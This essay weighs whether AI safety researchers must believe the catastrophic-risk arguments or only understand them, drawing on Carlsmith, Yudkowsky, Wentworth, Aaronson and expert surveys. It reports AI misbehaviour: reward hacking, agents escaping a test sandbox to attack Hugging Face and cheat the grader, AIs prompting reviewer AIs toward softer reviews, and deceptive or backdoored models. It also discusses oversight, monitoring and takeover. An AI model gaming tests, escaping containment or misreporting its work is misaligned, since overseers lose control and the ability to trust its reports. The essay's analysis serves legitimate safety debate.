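# Must AI safety researchers believe the catastrophic risk arguments, or only understand them?

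## What it means to believe, understand or be motivated by a risk argument

AI safety research is the technical study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Some researchers enter the field to fix faults in products that the public already uses. Others enter it because they think future systems could cause civilisation-scale harm, through human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. A danger of that size is called a catastrophic risk. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

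People disagree about whether researchers must fear an AI catastrophe to do useful work on preventing one, and the dispute bears on hiring, funding and admission to training programmes. Some of the confusion arises because people use "believe" for several different attitudes to the same argument.

### The argument in five steps

The risk argument is the chain of premises that leads from more capable AI to a serious chance of catastrophe. Writers cut the chain in different places. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has four links: capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses six. In five steps it runs like this:

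1. Developers build very capable AI systems.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from the goals their developers intended.
3. The difference may not show in testing.
4. Such systems could gain power, or people could hand it to them.
5. Correction may come too late.

The "very capable" systems Carlsmith has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. He expects strong incentives to build them because they would be useful.

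In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who rejects the overall argument, clearly describes two mechanisms that could give such a system the wrong goals. In the first, developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. The second is misgeneralisation, where a goal that works well in training fails in new surroundings. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

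Those are toy cases, but a larger one came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test graded them and cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report that summarises the outside investigation. The incident is decent evidence that agents can pursue a score in ways their developers did not intend, even outside a game world. It is much weaker evidence for the steps about power and late correction, since breaking into one company to cheat on a test falls far short of gaining power over humanity.

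Testing might miss the problem because researchers still find it hard to read a model's goals from its internal workings. A system that wanted something its developers would object to would also have a reason to hide it, as Thorstad grants. Carlsmith therefore words his premise about alignment as a comparison: it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.

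The step about power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals could all have reason to seek power, because more money, more computers and more freedom from interference usually help an agent get whatever it wants. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it. The premise also covers power that people give to AI, not only power that AI seizes. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, recalls that the Soviet Union built a system to launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed its leaders. People have already delegated that sort of authority to machines far less capable than the ones at issue.

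Societies mostly handle new technology by letting it spread and correcting problems as they appear, and Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions. He worries that institutions may adapt more slowly than AI systems improve, and that by then companies and users may depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off. In Carlsmith's version, unintended power-seeking first does more than a trillion dollars of damage, and some of this power-seeking then grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.

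A person can reject one threat model, meaning one specific account of how a harm would come about, and still expect a catastrophe. Nielsen comes close to that position. He thinks the basic danger is the destructive power that superintelligence would confer, such as the ability to design a pandemic virus, whether a human or a runaway machine uses that power. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole subject because they find runaway machines implausible. So someone who doesn't believe a particular risk argument doesn't necessarily think AI is safe.

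### Five attitudes that come apart

The least demanding attitude to a risk argument is knowing that it exists, which someone can learn from a newspaper headline. A person who understands the argument can also state it, work out what it implies for a research problem, and name what would count against it. For example, she can see that if bad goals may not show in testing, a safety test that scores only visible behaviour gives weaker evidence of safety than it seems to.

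Someone can also take a premise as a working assumption, treating it as given for a study without believing it. For example, an engineer might design a monitoring system as though the model were trying to deceive it. Believing the argument, or endorsing it, means thinking its premises are true enough to make catastrophe a serious possibility. Being motivated by the argument means that it is one of the person's reasons for doing the work at all.

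Six invented researchers show how these combine. All six know that the argument exists.

| Invented researcher | Understands it | Assumes it at work | Believes it | Motivated by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth has seen the headlines and builds speech recognition software | No | No | No | No |
| Anton can set the argument out on a whiteboard, thinks the step about power fails, and works on medical imaging | Yes | No | No | No |
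| Mina shares Anton's doubts but designs tests for deceptive models, because she finds the puzzle interesting | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Joel took the conclusion from friends he trusts, joined a safety group because of it, and cannot say which premise his project addresses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla thinks catastrophe is likely, builds monitoring tools on a company's safety team, and is there for the salary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
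| Tunde puts the chance at one in a thousand, would not call that serious, and works on it anyway because so much is at stake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Mina and Carla might produce the same paper. Joel has the conviction that some employers look for, but he would struggle to explain why his experiment matters. Anyone who asks whether safety researchers need to "take the risk seriously" has to say which of the three would meet that requirement.

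Real people fit the rows less neatly, but Thorstad is a good example of understanding without belief. He restates Carlsmith's six premises fairly, then identifies the one claim he thinks they depend on. He agrees that power would help an agent reach many goals, but he argues that the agent won't necessarily pursue power regardless of the consequences. Money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The risk argument requires AI systems that want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this.

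Some of Thorstad's evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that a chatbot can recite the right reasons, but the same kind of model may act differently as an agent trying to maximise a score, as the Hugging Face attack suggests. Still, Thorstad clearly understands the arguments he rejects.

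Nielsen writes that many sceptics have never seriously tried to understand the best form of the argument they dismiss, and look for small holes instead. He is just as critical about motives on the other side. Technical alignment researchers at the big companies can earn enormous sums working on problems they enjoy, for a cause their friends admire. These rewards don't make a researcher insincere, but they make motives very hard to judge from outside, because a well-paid believer has both money and conviction as reasons to do the same job.

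An interviewer can test whether someone understands a risk argument by asking questions with better and worse answers, but must rely mostly on the person's word about belief and motive. Interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, which the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, illustrate this difficulty. In them, SMARTmania reports, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

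### Belief comes in degrees

People's credence in this argument, meaning the probability they give to its claim, varies very widely. The table above simplifies this to yes or no.

This can happen without anyone being unreasonable. Suppose a researcher gives each of the five steps a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have come true. Multiplying these gives 59%. A colleague who gives each step 46% ends up at 2%. She considers every premise about as likely as not, yet her total is about thirty times lower. Carlsmith built his estimate in this way. For the period up to 2070, he gave 65% to the relevant systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to alignment being much harder than building misaligned but attractive systems, 65% to high-impact power-seeking, 40% to that scaling up to full disempowerment, and 95% to such an outcome counting as an existential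 catastrophe. The product is about 5%. A year later, he had raised his estimate to above 10%.

Both imaginary colleagues may count as believers, since most people would consider either a 2% or a 60% chance of losing everything a serious possibility. But calling them both believers hides a very large disagreement about how the world is likely to go.

Published estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, or "P(doom)" in slang, span nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, at effectively zero. These are two people's public statements. Field's own survey of 111 experts did not ask for a probability, so we can't tell from it where most experts fall between the two.

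The largest recent source for that is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median probability given for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The organisers invited nearly 20,000 researchers with papers at leading AI venues, and about a tenth replied. The organisers suspect that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The median was 5% in the 2023 round, little more than a year earlier.

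The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band when organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience beforehand a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who attend a talk on AI extinction risk are a self-selected group, and company insiders are self-selected in a different way. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In the Palisade interviews, Nanda says at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. Palisade recruited through its own contacts and concedes that the sample is not representative.

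Estimates of catastrophic risk depend as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which helps explain why its result sounds far gloomier than the AI Impacts result. Estimates from a single panel also vary with the definition. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two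 experts who agree on everything after the first step of the argument could therefore still differ fivefold because one expects faster progress.

Even a researcher who thinks AI has a high chance of ending in disaster, such as one in ten, may be more concerned about something else. Portfolio compares the AI Impacts figures with a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when asked an open question. The two results do not contradict each other, since the samples and methods differ.

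To the question whether safety researchers must believe the catastrophic risk arguments, or only understand them, there are three main answers:

- They must believe them, because only someone who thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility will choose the problems that matter for preventing it and stay with them.
- They need only understand them, because a person who can follow the argument to its consequences for research can do the work on a working assumption.
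- They need neither, because research that makes AI systems behave as intended under unusual or hostile inputs, or that reduces the harms AI already causes, also helps against catastrophe, whatever the researcher thinks of the argument.

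## The case that researchers must accept the argument

The view that safety researchers must believe the risk argument draws its best support from the people most alarmed by it. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Neither man sets out a tidy argument about who should do the research, but their writings and those of a few allies contain the parts of one:

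1. The hardest alignment problems will appear only in systems far more capable than today's.
2. Experiments on today's systems therefore give little guidance about which problems to work on.
3. A researcher has to choose problems by her picture of how advanced AI will behave and go wrong.
4. Without that picture she will choose what she can measure and publish, and drift away from the problems that matter.

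### Problems that appear too late

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky points out that developers survive the mistakes they make with weak AI systems and can learn from them, but a serious mistake with a system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Some problems may also not appear in weaker systems. An AI has no reason to seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it expects to win, so people who study weaker systems won't see this behavior.

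Yudkowsky allows that researchers who correctly foresee a problem can try to provoke it in a weak system and study it there. They need the picture of the future to do this, since nobody would build an experiment to produce deception without first suspecting that AI systems might deceive. But he doubts that researchers will foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work in a much stronger system. His example is an AI that behaves well to fool its developers. If that problem comes about midway in the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear, around half of them will appear only after it.

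Soares gives his own version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems begin to work very well in areas far from their training but their alignment fails to carry over. Humans went through something similar when they began to reshape the world in ways that chimpanzees can't. Soares then reviews a range of research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects this problem.

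The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a more everyday illustration. A reader posted it under the computer scientist Boaz Barak's response, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of the country, so you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople were watching and could have thrown him out, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that applying any lesson from a weak AI to a strong one depends on an untested theory of how minds change in between.

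### Who can do the work, according to Yudkowsky

In the last items of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he thinks most researchers in the field pick problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He also thinks the field can't recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He doesn't think hiring famous geniuses at $5 million each would help much either, because they made their names in fields where people quickly find out whether an idea works. He concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading have a better chance than someone off the street, especially if they are in their twenties.

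He then asks far more of core alignment researchers than belief. Beyond reading the essay and agreeing with it, they must have "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He sets this requirement because some of his analysis is bound to be wrong, and he thinks finding the errors takes the same ability as writing the list. He even finds it hard to feel hopeful about people who noticed the danger only once somebody else had persuaded them.

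Joel, the hypothetical researcher who took the conclusion from friends he trusts, fails this test. So do most of the people Yudkowsky has convinced. An employer who screened applicants for belief could not cite Yudkowsky in support, because his standard is closer to an extreme form of understanding, which requires seeing the problems for oneself, including those nobody has pointed out.

He probably wouldn't separate understanding the argument from believing it so sharply. At the start of the essay, he says that readers who don't see for themselves why its background premises are true need a different introduction. He seems to treat disagreement with those premises as a sign of not understanding them. That doesn't account for a critic like Thorstad, who can restate the argument fairly and still reject it.

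Yudkowsky also claimed that nobody else had managed to write such a list, which drew objections on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. Commenting on the post, Evan Hubinger named five important difficulties that the list leaves out. One is that training a model against hostile inputs can never guarantee that it isn't deceptive, because a deceptive model could wait for a signal that it can recognise but its trainers can't produce. Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to list more central difficulties, and that many people would still benefit from a list of a hundred less central ones. Another commenter said they had learned little from the list. A third said Yudkowsky's claim to have worked everything out unprompted is hard to reconcile with his published account of how he came to his views.

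These comments are good evidence that Yudkowsky was less alone than he thought, but not that core work needs the ability he describes. He only asserts that it does, and he admits that he doesn't know what the ability consists of or how to teach it.

### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about the field, gives the fullest account of how researchers drift. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he retells the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most safety researchers are doing the same, and blames two processes.

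One is selection, which he illustrates with two people, Alice and Bob, who have just entered the field through a training programme or a small grant. Alice tries to work out how to make an AI report what it really knows. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a human judges them. He soon has some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work has made humanity safer. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left will be working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

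The other process happens inside one person's head. Carol works on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If it did, they could no longer trust any feedback about whether their methods work. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without that feedback, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that her work will help with near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems.

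Wentworth applies the same idea to companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with racing, even if he is sincerely worried.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, made a similar complaint in 2023. He cited estimates of about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of roughly 400 staff worked on scalable alignment. He thought the core difficulty was that developers train AI systems by having people judge the results, which stops working when people can no longer tell whether the results are good. He reviewed the field's main research programmes and found very little that seemed likely to solve this within five years. The head counts are now out of date, but his complaint about focus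 doesn't depend on them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt and has worked on the problem for about a decade, gives the most recent version in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025). He calls the most important problems "illegible", meaning hard to state clearly or show progress on. People who work on them are less likely to get funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* sees the same incentive in academic research, which rewards impressive results but often neglects useful theory because progress there is harder to define.

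More researchers might not fix this. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that many people can study current AI systems in parallel, but conceptual work has to happen in sequence because each idea depends on earlier ones. In the worst case, completing a theory might require a new generation of researchers who grew up with the half-finished version. If that's right, adding people to study current systems will produce more papers without bringing the theory much closer.

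### Do the hardest problems really stay hidden?

The whole argument depends on its first step, which Barak disputes. Barak, a Harvard professor who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence. He expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the one before.

In the discussion that followed, Barak extended the story about Bob. He wrote that there will be many Bobs, each doing more responsible work than the last, from an intern's job to something like running a town. The danger would stay hidden only if all of them concealed their intentions perfectly while still failing at plenty of other tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects visible failures that grow in size, so if humanity loses, it will have had many chances and missed them all. In the meantime, researchers can watch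 which alignment methods keep working as systems improve.

Yudkowsky answers that a gradual path still ends in a situation where failure kills the observer, so the methods still have to work under conditions in which nobody has tested them. Other participants added that developers could fix every deception they catch and still miss the most important one, because the AI would be hiding it. Another sceptic of the book replied that the differences between two situations may not matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

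Barak's reply is convincing about failures that an AI has no reason to hide, but much less convincing about failures it is trying to hide, which Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most. However, their argument holds only if most of the important problems cannot be studied with experiments, and some of them now can be.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that when current systems are used for work that is hard to check, the user often seems to be making good progress, then finds out that things went much less well than they appeared. An AI that sets up other AIs to review its work sometimes gives them instructions that lead to softer reviews, which the author tentatively attributes to a learned habit of playing down problems. This is a mild, everyday form of the difficulty Aschenbrenner described in telling good work from work that merely looks good,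 and researchers can now study it without any picture of superintelligence. More dramatic cases have also been in the news, such as Claude's malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026).

Many people at the AI companies take this as a reason for optimism. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But one pessimist in the discussion of Barak's review wants companies to bring today's failures close to zero before they build anything stronger, since their methods don't yet work reliably even in the easy cases. Another warns that falling failure rates would look like progress while the deeper problem remained.

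The risk may also depend heavily on how long researchers can work with nearly human-level AI before it becomes clearly superintelligent. One commenter on *The problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, suggests that three years of such work would make a takeover look about a third as likely. That is one person's guess. If researchers do get those three years, they can use experiments to correct their picture of the danger, so it matters less whether they started with the right one.

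### Believers drift, and disagree about the core

Nothing in Wentworth's story suggests that Alice, Bob or Carol, his three example researchers, doubts the risk argument. They join safety programmes and choose safety problems, yet Bob and Carol drift towards the easier ones. His account therefore supports the claim that researchers drift, but gives no reason to think that believers drift less.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit for technical skill, which has little to do with belief. He wants people at about the level of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience, preferably in a community of their own. He blames recruitment through student clubs run by effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a priority. Those clubs are among the most likely places on a campus to find people who accept the risk argument,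 but Wentworth complains that their members lack the technical skill to see any way into the hard problems.

Wentworth's own history also supports this. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), he urges researchers to work on the most important problems in their field. He says he learned this the hard way, before he started working on alignment, so he didn't get the habit from the AI risk argument.

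A defender could answer that belief is necessary but not sufficient. That's a fair reply, but it needs evidence that people without the belief do worse. Wentworth offers none, and says openly that he takes the claim about streetlighting as given. A later reviewer of his post accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in a leading training programme, and argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of problems that researchers can make progress on.

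Belief also does little to settle which problems are core. Aschenbrenner thought alignment was a machine learning problem, doubted that abstract theory would help, and wanted more experiments that mimicked the difficulty of supervising superhuman AI. Wentworth sees promise in the people who attend ILIAD, a theory conference. Benson-Tilsen warns that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will end up working on whatever is easiest to study, and wants them to ask what a mind is. He also compared one kind of theory to mathematicians screwing around, and a commenter on his essay wanted him to debate someone with more faith in it. All three think the field neglects its core problem, but a researcher who followed one of them could be wasting her time according to another.

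Benson-Tilsen thinks that nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution, that no list of the right problems exists, and that newcomers have to work the problems out for themselves. He therefore asks them to doubt as much as possible and defer to others as little as possible. He also wants them to invent a complete proposal for safe AI, find the basic reason it can't work, and repeat this at least five times. This is good advice, but it fits poorly with requiring newcomers to accept the argument, because someone who adopted the conclusion in order to join the field would already be deferring on the field's biggest question.

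Aschenbrenner offers even weaker support for this case. He wrote that people needn't believe in extreme scenarios to take scalable alignment seriously. For example, a company that uses a superhuman AI to plan its business would want to know whether the plan breaks the law, and might have no way to check. He wanted to bring in excellent machine learning researchers from outside the field, and an argument that persuades people who doubt the catastrophe is useful for that.

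The claim that people without the belief drift away from core problems also has a possible counterexample. MIRI tried for years to describe an agent that would let people switch it off, and Yudkowsky reports that the effort failed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the same problem sceptically, asking whether the usual ways of presenting it strengthen the case for existential risk. It concludes that a clearer view of the problem may weaken traditional versions of that case and also help to guide technical solutions, some of which make AI systems considerably less useful. A single paper can't show that sceptics generally work on core problems, and believers had already identified the problem this paper examines. A new problem that sceptics spotted first would be a much stronger counterexample.

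### What belief could add

The best remaining argument for belief is that it helps researchers persevere. Yudkowsky asks why anyone who can win funding and publish papers would switch to a harder project on which they will probably fail. A researcher who thinks human survival depends on that project has a reason to switch. A colleague who understands the problem equally well but doesn't expect a catastrophe may reasonably stay with work that brings funding and publications.

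Belief can also make self-deception more tempting. Carol needs her easier work to be useful because she cares about the outcome, while someone with less at stake could admit that it is merely interesting. Benson-Tilsen sees this danger and would rather people say plainly that working on the hard problems takes too great a sacrifice than take a related job and persuade themselves that they are solving those problems.

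Curiosity, as well as fear for humanity, can keep people working on a hard problem for years. Another reviewer of Wentworth's post, who liked much of it, thinks researchers with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve the whole problem. Mina, who designs tests for deceptive models because she enjoys the puzzle, might keep going longer than a believer who needs to feel they are saving the world.

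## The case that understanding the argument is enough

Mina, the invented researcher who designs tests for deceptive models, doubts that AI systems would ever gain power over humanity. At work, she still treats each model as if it might be deceiving her. People who think understanding is enough would say that her doubts do no harm. To design a good test, she has to work out what follows from the argument's premises, which she can do without believing them. Her colleagues can check the test without knowing what she believes.

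Scientists often work this way, and philosophers of science have spent decades explaining why it can be reasonable.

### Working on a theory without believing it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists who accept a theory need only believe that it gets the observable facts right and commit to working with it. L. Jonathan Cohen instead defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't switch on at will, and acceptance as a decision to use a claim as a premise. Larry Laudan argued that scientists can have good reason to pursue a promising theory before anyone has enough evidence to accept it.

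In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), Will Fleisher draws on this work to describe an attitude he calls endorsement. His example is Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she thinks they are probably right. But few people are working on a newer idea, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up. She plans her research around it, defends it in print and sticks with it when colleagues object. Outside work, she admits she doesn't believe it.

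Fleisher thinks Ellie is being an excellent scientist, because a field needs some people to work on ideas that currently look unlikely. In his view, it is irrational to believe an idea you consider more likely to be false than true. But it can be rational to endorse that idea, provided you don't know it to be false and are trying to help the whole field find the truth.

Mina only has to reason from the premise that models are deceptive and let it shape her experiments, which requires less than endorsement. Ellie argues for her theory in public, and Fleisher thinks endorsers should feel obliged to defend theirs, but Mina doesn't have to persuade anyone that models are deceptive. She is more like an engineer who uses Newton's mechanics to build a bridge, a case Fleisher deliberately excludes from endorsement. Physicists know that Newton's theory is strictly false, but engineers can still use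 it to build sound bridges. The comparison is somewhat generous to Mina, since Newton's theory is very nearly true at the scale of bridges. Still, it suggests that even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, as Yann LeCun does, could in principle design a good test for deception, though he would have less reason to do so.

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, go further and defend scientists who publish conclusions they don't believe. Their main historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912, he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of bound pairs of material particles, one positive and one negative, although he knew that the evidence on the whole favoured a rival wave theory. In 1910, he wrote privately to Arnold Sommerfeld that his own theory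 seemed the best model available for now, and that he had no right to claim more. Two years later, an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which his theory could not explain. Dang and Bright think he still behaved as a scientist should, because a field makes progress when its members put forward ideas for others to attack.

Bragg is a better precedent for someone who is unsure about the risk argument than for someone who rejects it, because calling a theory the best model available is weaker than believing it but still far from thinking it false. Ellie's situation is closer to Mina's, but Ellie is invented.

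Dang and Bright also limit their claim to what scientists tell each other. They think statements to policymakers must meet a different standard, because outsiders can't be expected to know that a confident conclusion in a journal may be only a proposal. This limit is important in AI safety, where the author of a technical paper may soon be advising a government. Mina can write "assume the model is trying to deceive us" in a paper, but if a legislator asks her how likely a catastrophe is, she should say what she believes.

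### Research guides that don't require belief

Some of the field's own research guides can be useful to people like Mina. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They say in the preface that their main goal isn't to show that such a catastrophe is likely. For each direction, they give examples of existing work, a warning about possible side effects, and a scenario in which the research could help, which they stress is not a prediction. A reader can therefore judge whether a piece of research would help in a given scenario without first deciding how likely that scenario is.

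Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES mainly for researchers who already have some intellectual or practical interest in preventing extinction, though, rather than for doubters, and at one point they describe their readers as already concerned. Mina's curiosity would probably count as such an interest, but they don't try to recruit people who think the subject is nonsense.

Critch and Krueger want researchers to ask which safety techniques will carry over to more capable systems, because techniques that work only on today's systems could give developers a false sense of security. Someone who doubts the catastrophic risk arguments might be good at answering this question because she is hard to impress, as long as she knows what might change as systems become more capable.

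In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) acknowledge that many people think an existential catastrophe is unlikely, but argue that preparing for unlikely disasters is still sensible. Their guide ends with 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers, none of which is about how likely a catastrophe is.

The researcher has to name the dangers her work addresses and describe a future in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. She has to say how it might backfire, for example by making AI systems more capable in general. She also has to consider whether her method would make a system less useful, because companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to drop a method that did. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that she also say what would change her mind.

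Anomaly detection means noticing when a system meets an unfamiliar situation or behaves strangely. It could help reveal misuse, unexpected new abilities and perhaps deception. But image classifiers tend to get better at detecting anomalies as they become more accurate, so a researcher needs to show that her method improves detection by more than general progress would have. She can measure this whether or not she believes the catastrophic risk arguments.

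All four authors take the risk seriously, so their guides show that believers can describe useful work in terms that doubters could follow, but not that doubters have followed them. People can also fill in a questionnaire badly. Almost any project helps in some imaginable future, and a researcher with a shallow grasp of the argument could easily invent a future that suits their project.

### The Reform position

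In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing who was then spending a year at OpenAI, describes a position between believing the catastrophic risk arguments and rejecting them. He jokes that the field now has Orthodox and Reform branches. The Orthodox, led by Yudkowsky and MIRI, worry mostly about an AI system that deceives people while working to destroy them, and that might go from looking harmless to plotting against humanity within hours or days. The Reform branch takes that possibility seriously but worries at least as much about people using AI as a weapon. It expects any disaster to develop slowly and in plain sight, and it sees research on existing systems as one of the few ways to find out which safety ideas work.

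Reformers therefore believe that AI could threaten civilisation, but they doubt the threat model that has shaped much of the field. Aaronson had known the arguments since about 2006, and in 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he had never fully endorsed or dismissed them. He had stayed away from the field for a different reason. He thinks scientists need either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data as an outside check on their ideas. In his view, alignment had neither until language models gave researchers something to test.

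Filan then asked whether Aaronson found the work interesting enough to spend a year on, even if it had little to do with AI causing doom, and Aaronson said yes. At least one capable scientist, then, understood the argument for over fifteen years and joined when he saw a way to make progress, though he believed it no more or less than before.

In a comment on Aaronson's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended the Orthodox branch. He thought some of Aaronson's contrasts were roughly right but that others misrepresented the Orthodox view. He pointed out that even Yudkowsky has often talked about a transition lasting six months. Kokotajlo agreed that it is hard to learn about dangerous AI from reality, and said this is a central reason for Orthodox pessimism, since people are terrible at solving problems without feedback. He asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image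 generator, would show anyone how to align an agent that might be deceiving them.

That was a very good question in 2022. When an image generator draws hands badly, people can see the mistake. Aaronson gave his best answer in the interview with Filan. He predicted that AI systems would learn to deceive gradually, as they learn everything else, and would be bad at it first. Someone had asked a GPT model to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and it wrote code containing a condition named "not five". Aaronson compared its skill at deception to a preschooler's. He conceded that his approach would fail if a system jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit his prediction of gradual learning better than a sudden jump, but they don't settle the worry about hidden failures that Barak's critics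 raised.

Boaz Barak defended a similar position with Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), three years before he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They grant that AI may far surpass humans in many fields and that someone may build a system with long-term goals. But they think a takeover also requires that, in several key areas, only systems with long-term goals will be powerful. If that is false, humans can defend themselves with equally powerful AI tools that only carry out short tasks, such as writing a program or designing a bridge.

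They doubt this premise mainly because the distant future, like the weather, is so unpredictable that extra intelligence soon stops helping forecasters. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which the heads of large companies averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, as evidence that long-term leadership depends less on raw cognitive ability. I wouldn't put much weight on differences between Swedish men when judging a machine that might be far outside the human range.

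But their doubts gave them a research agenda, because they knew exactly which premise they rejected. They want to build powerful systems restricted to short tasks, use them to monitor other AI systems and protect computers from hackers, and study what neural networks represent internally. They also want to test how noise and unpredictability affect AI systems of different sizes, partly because the results could show whether their own argument is right.

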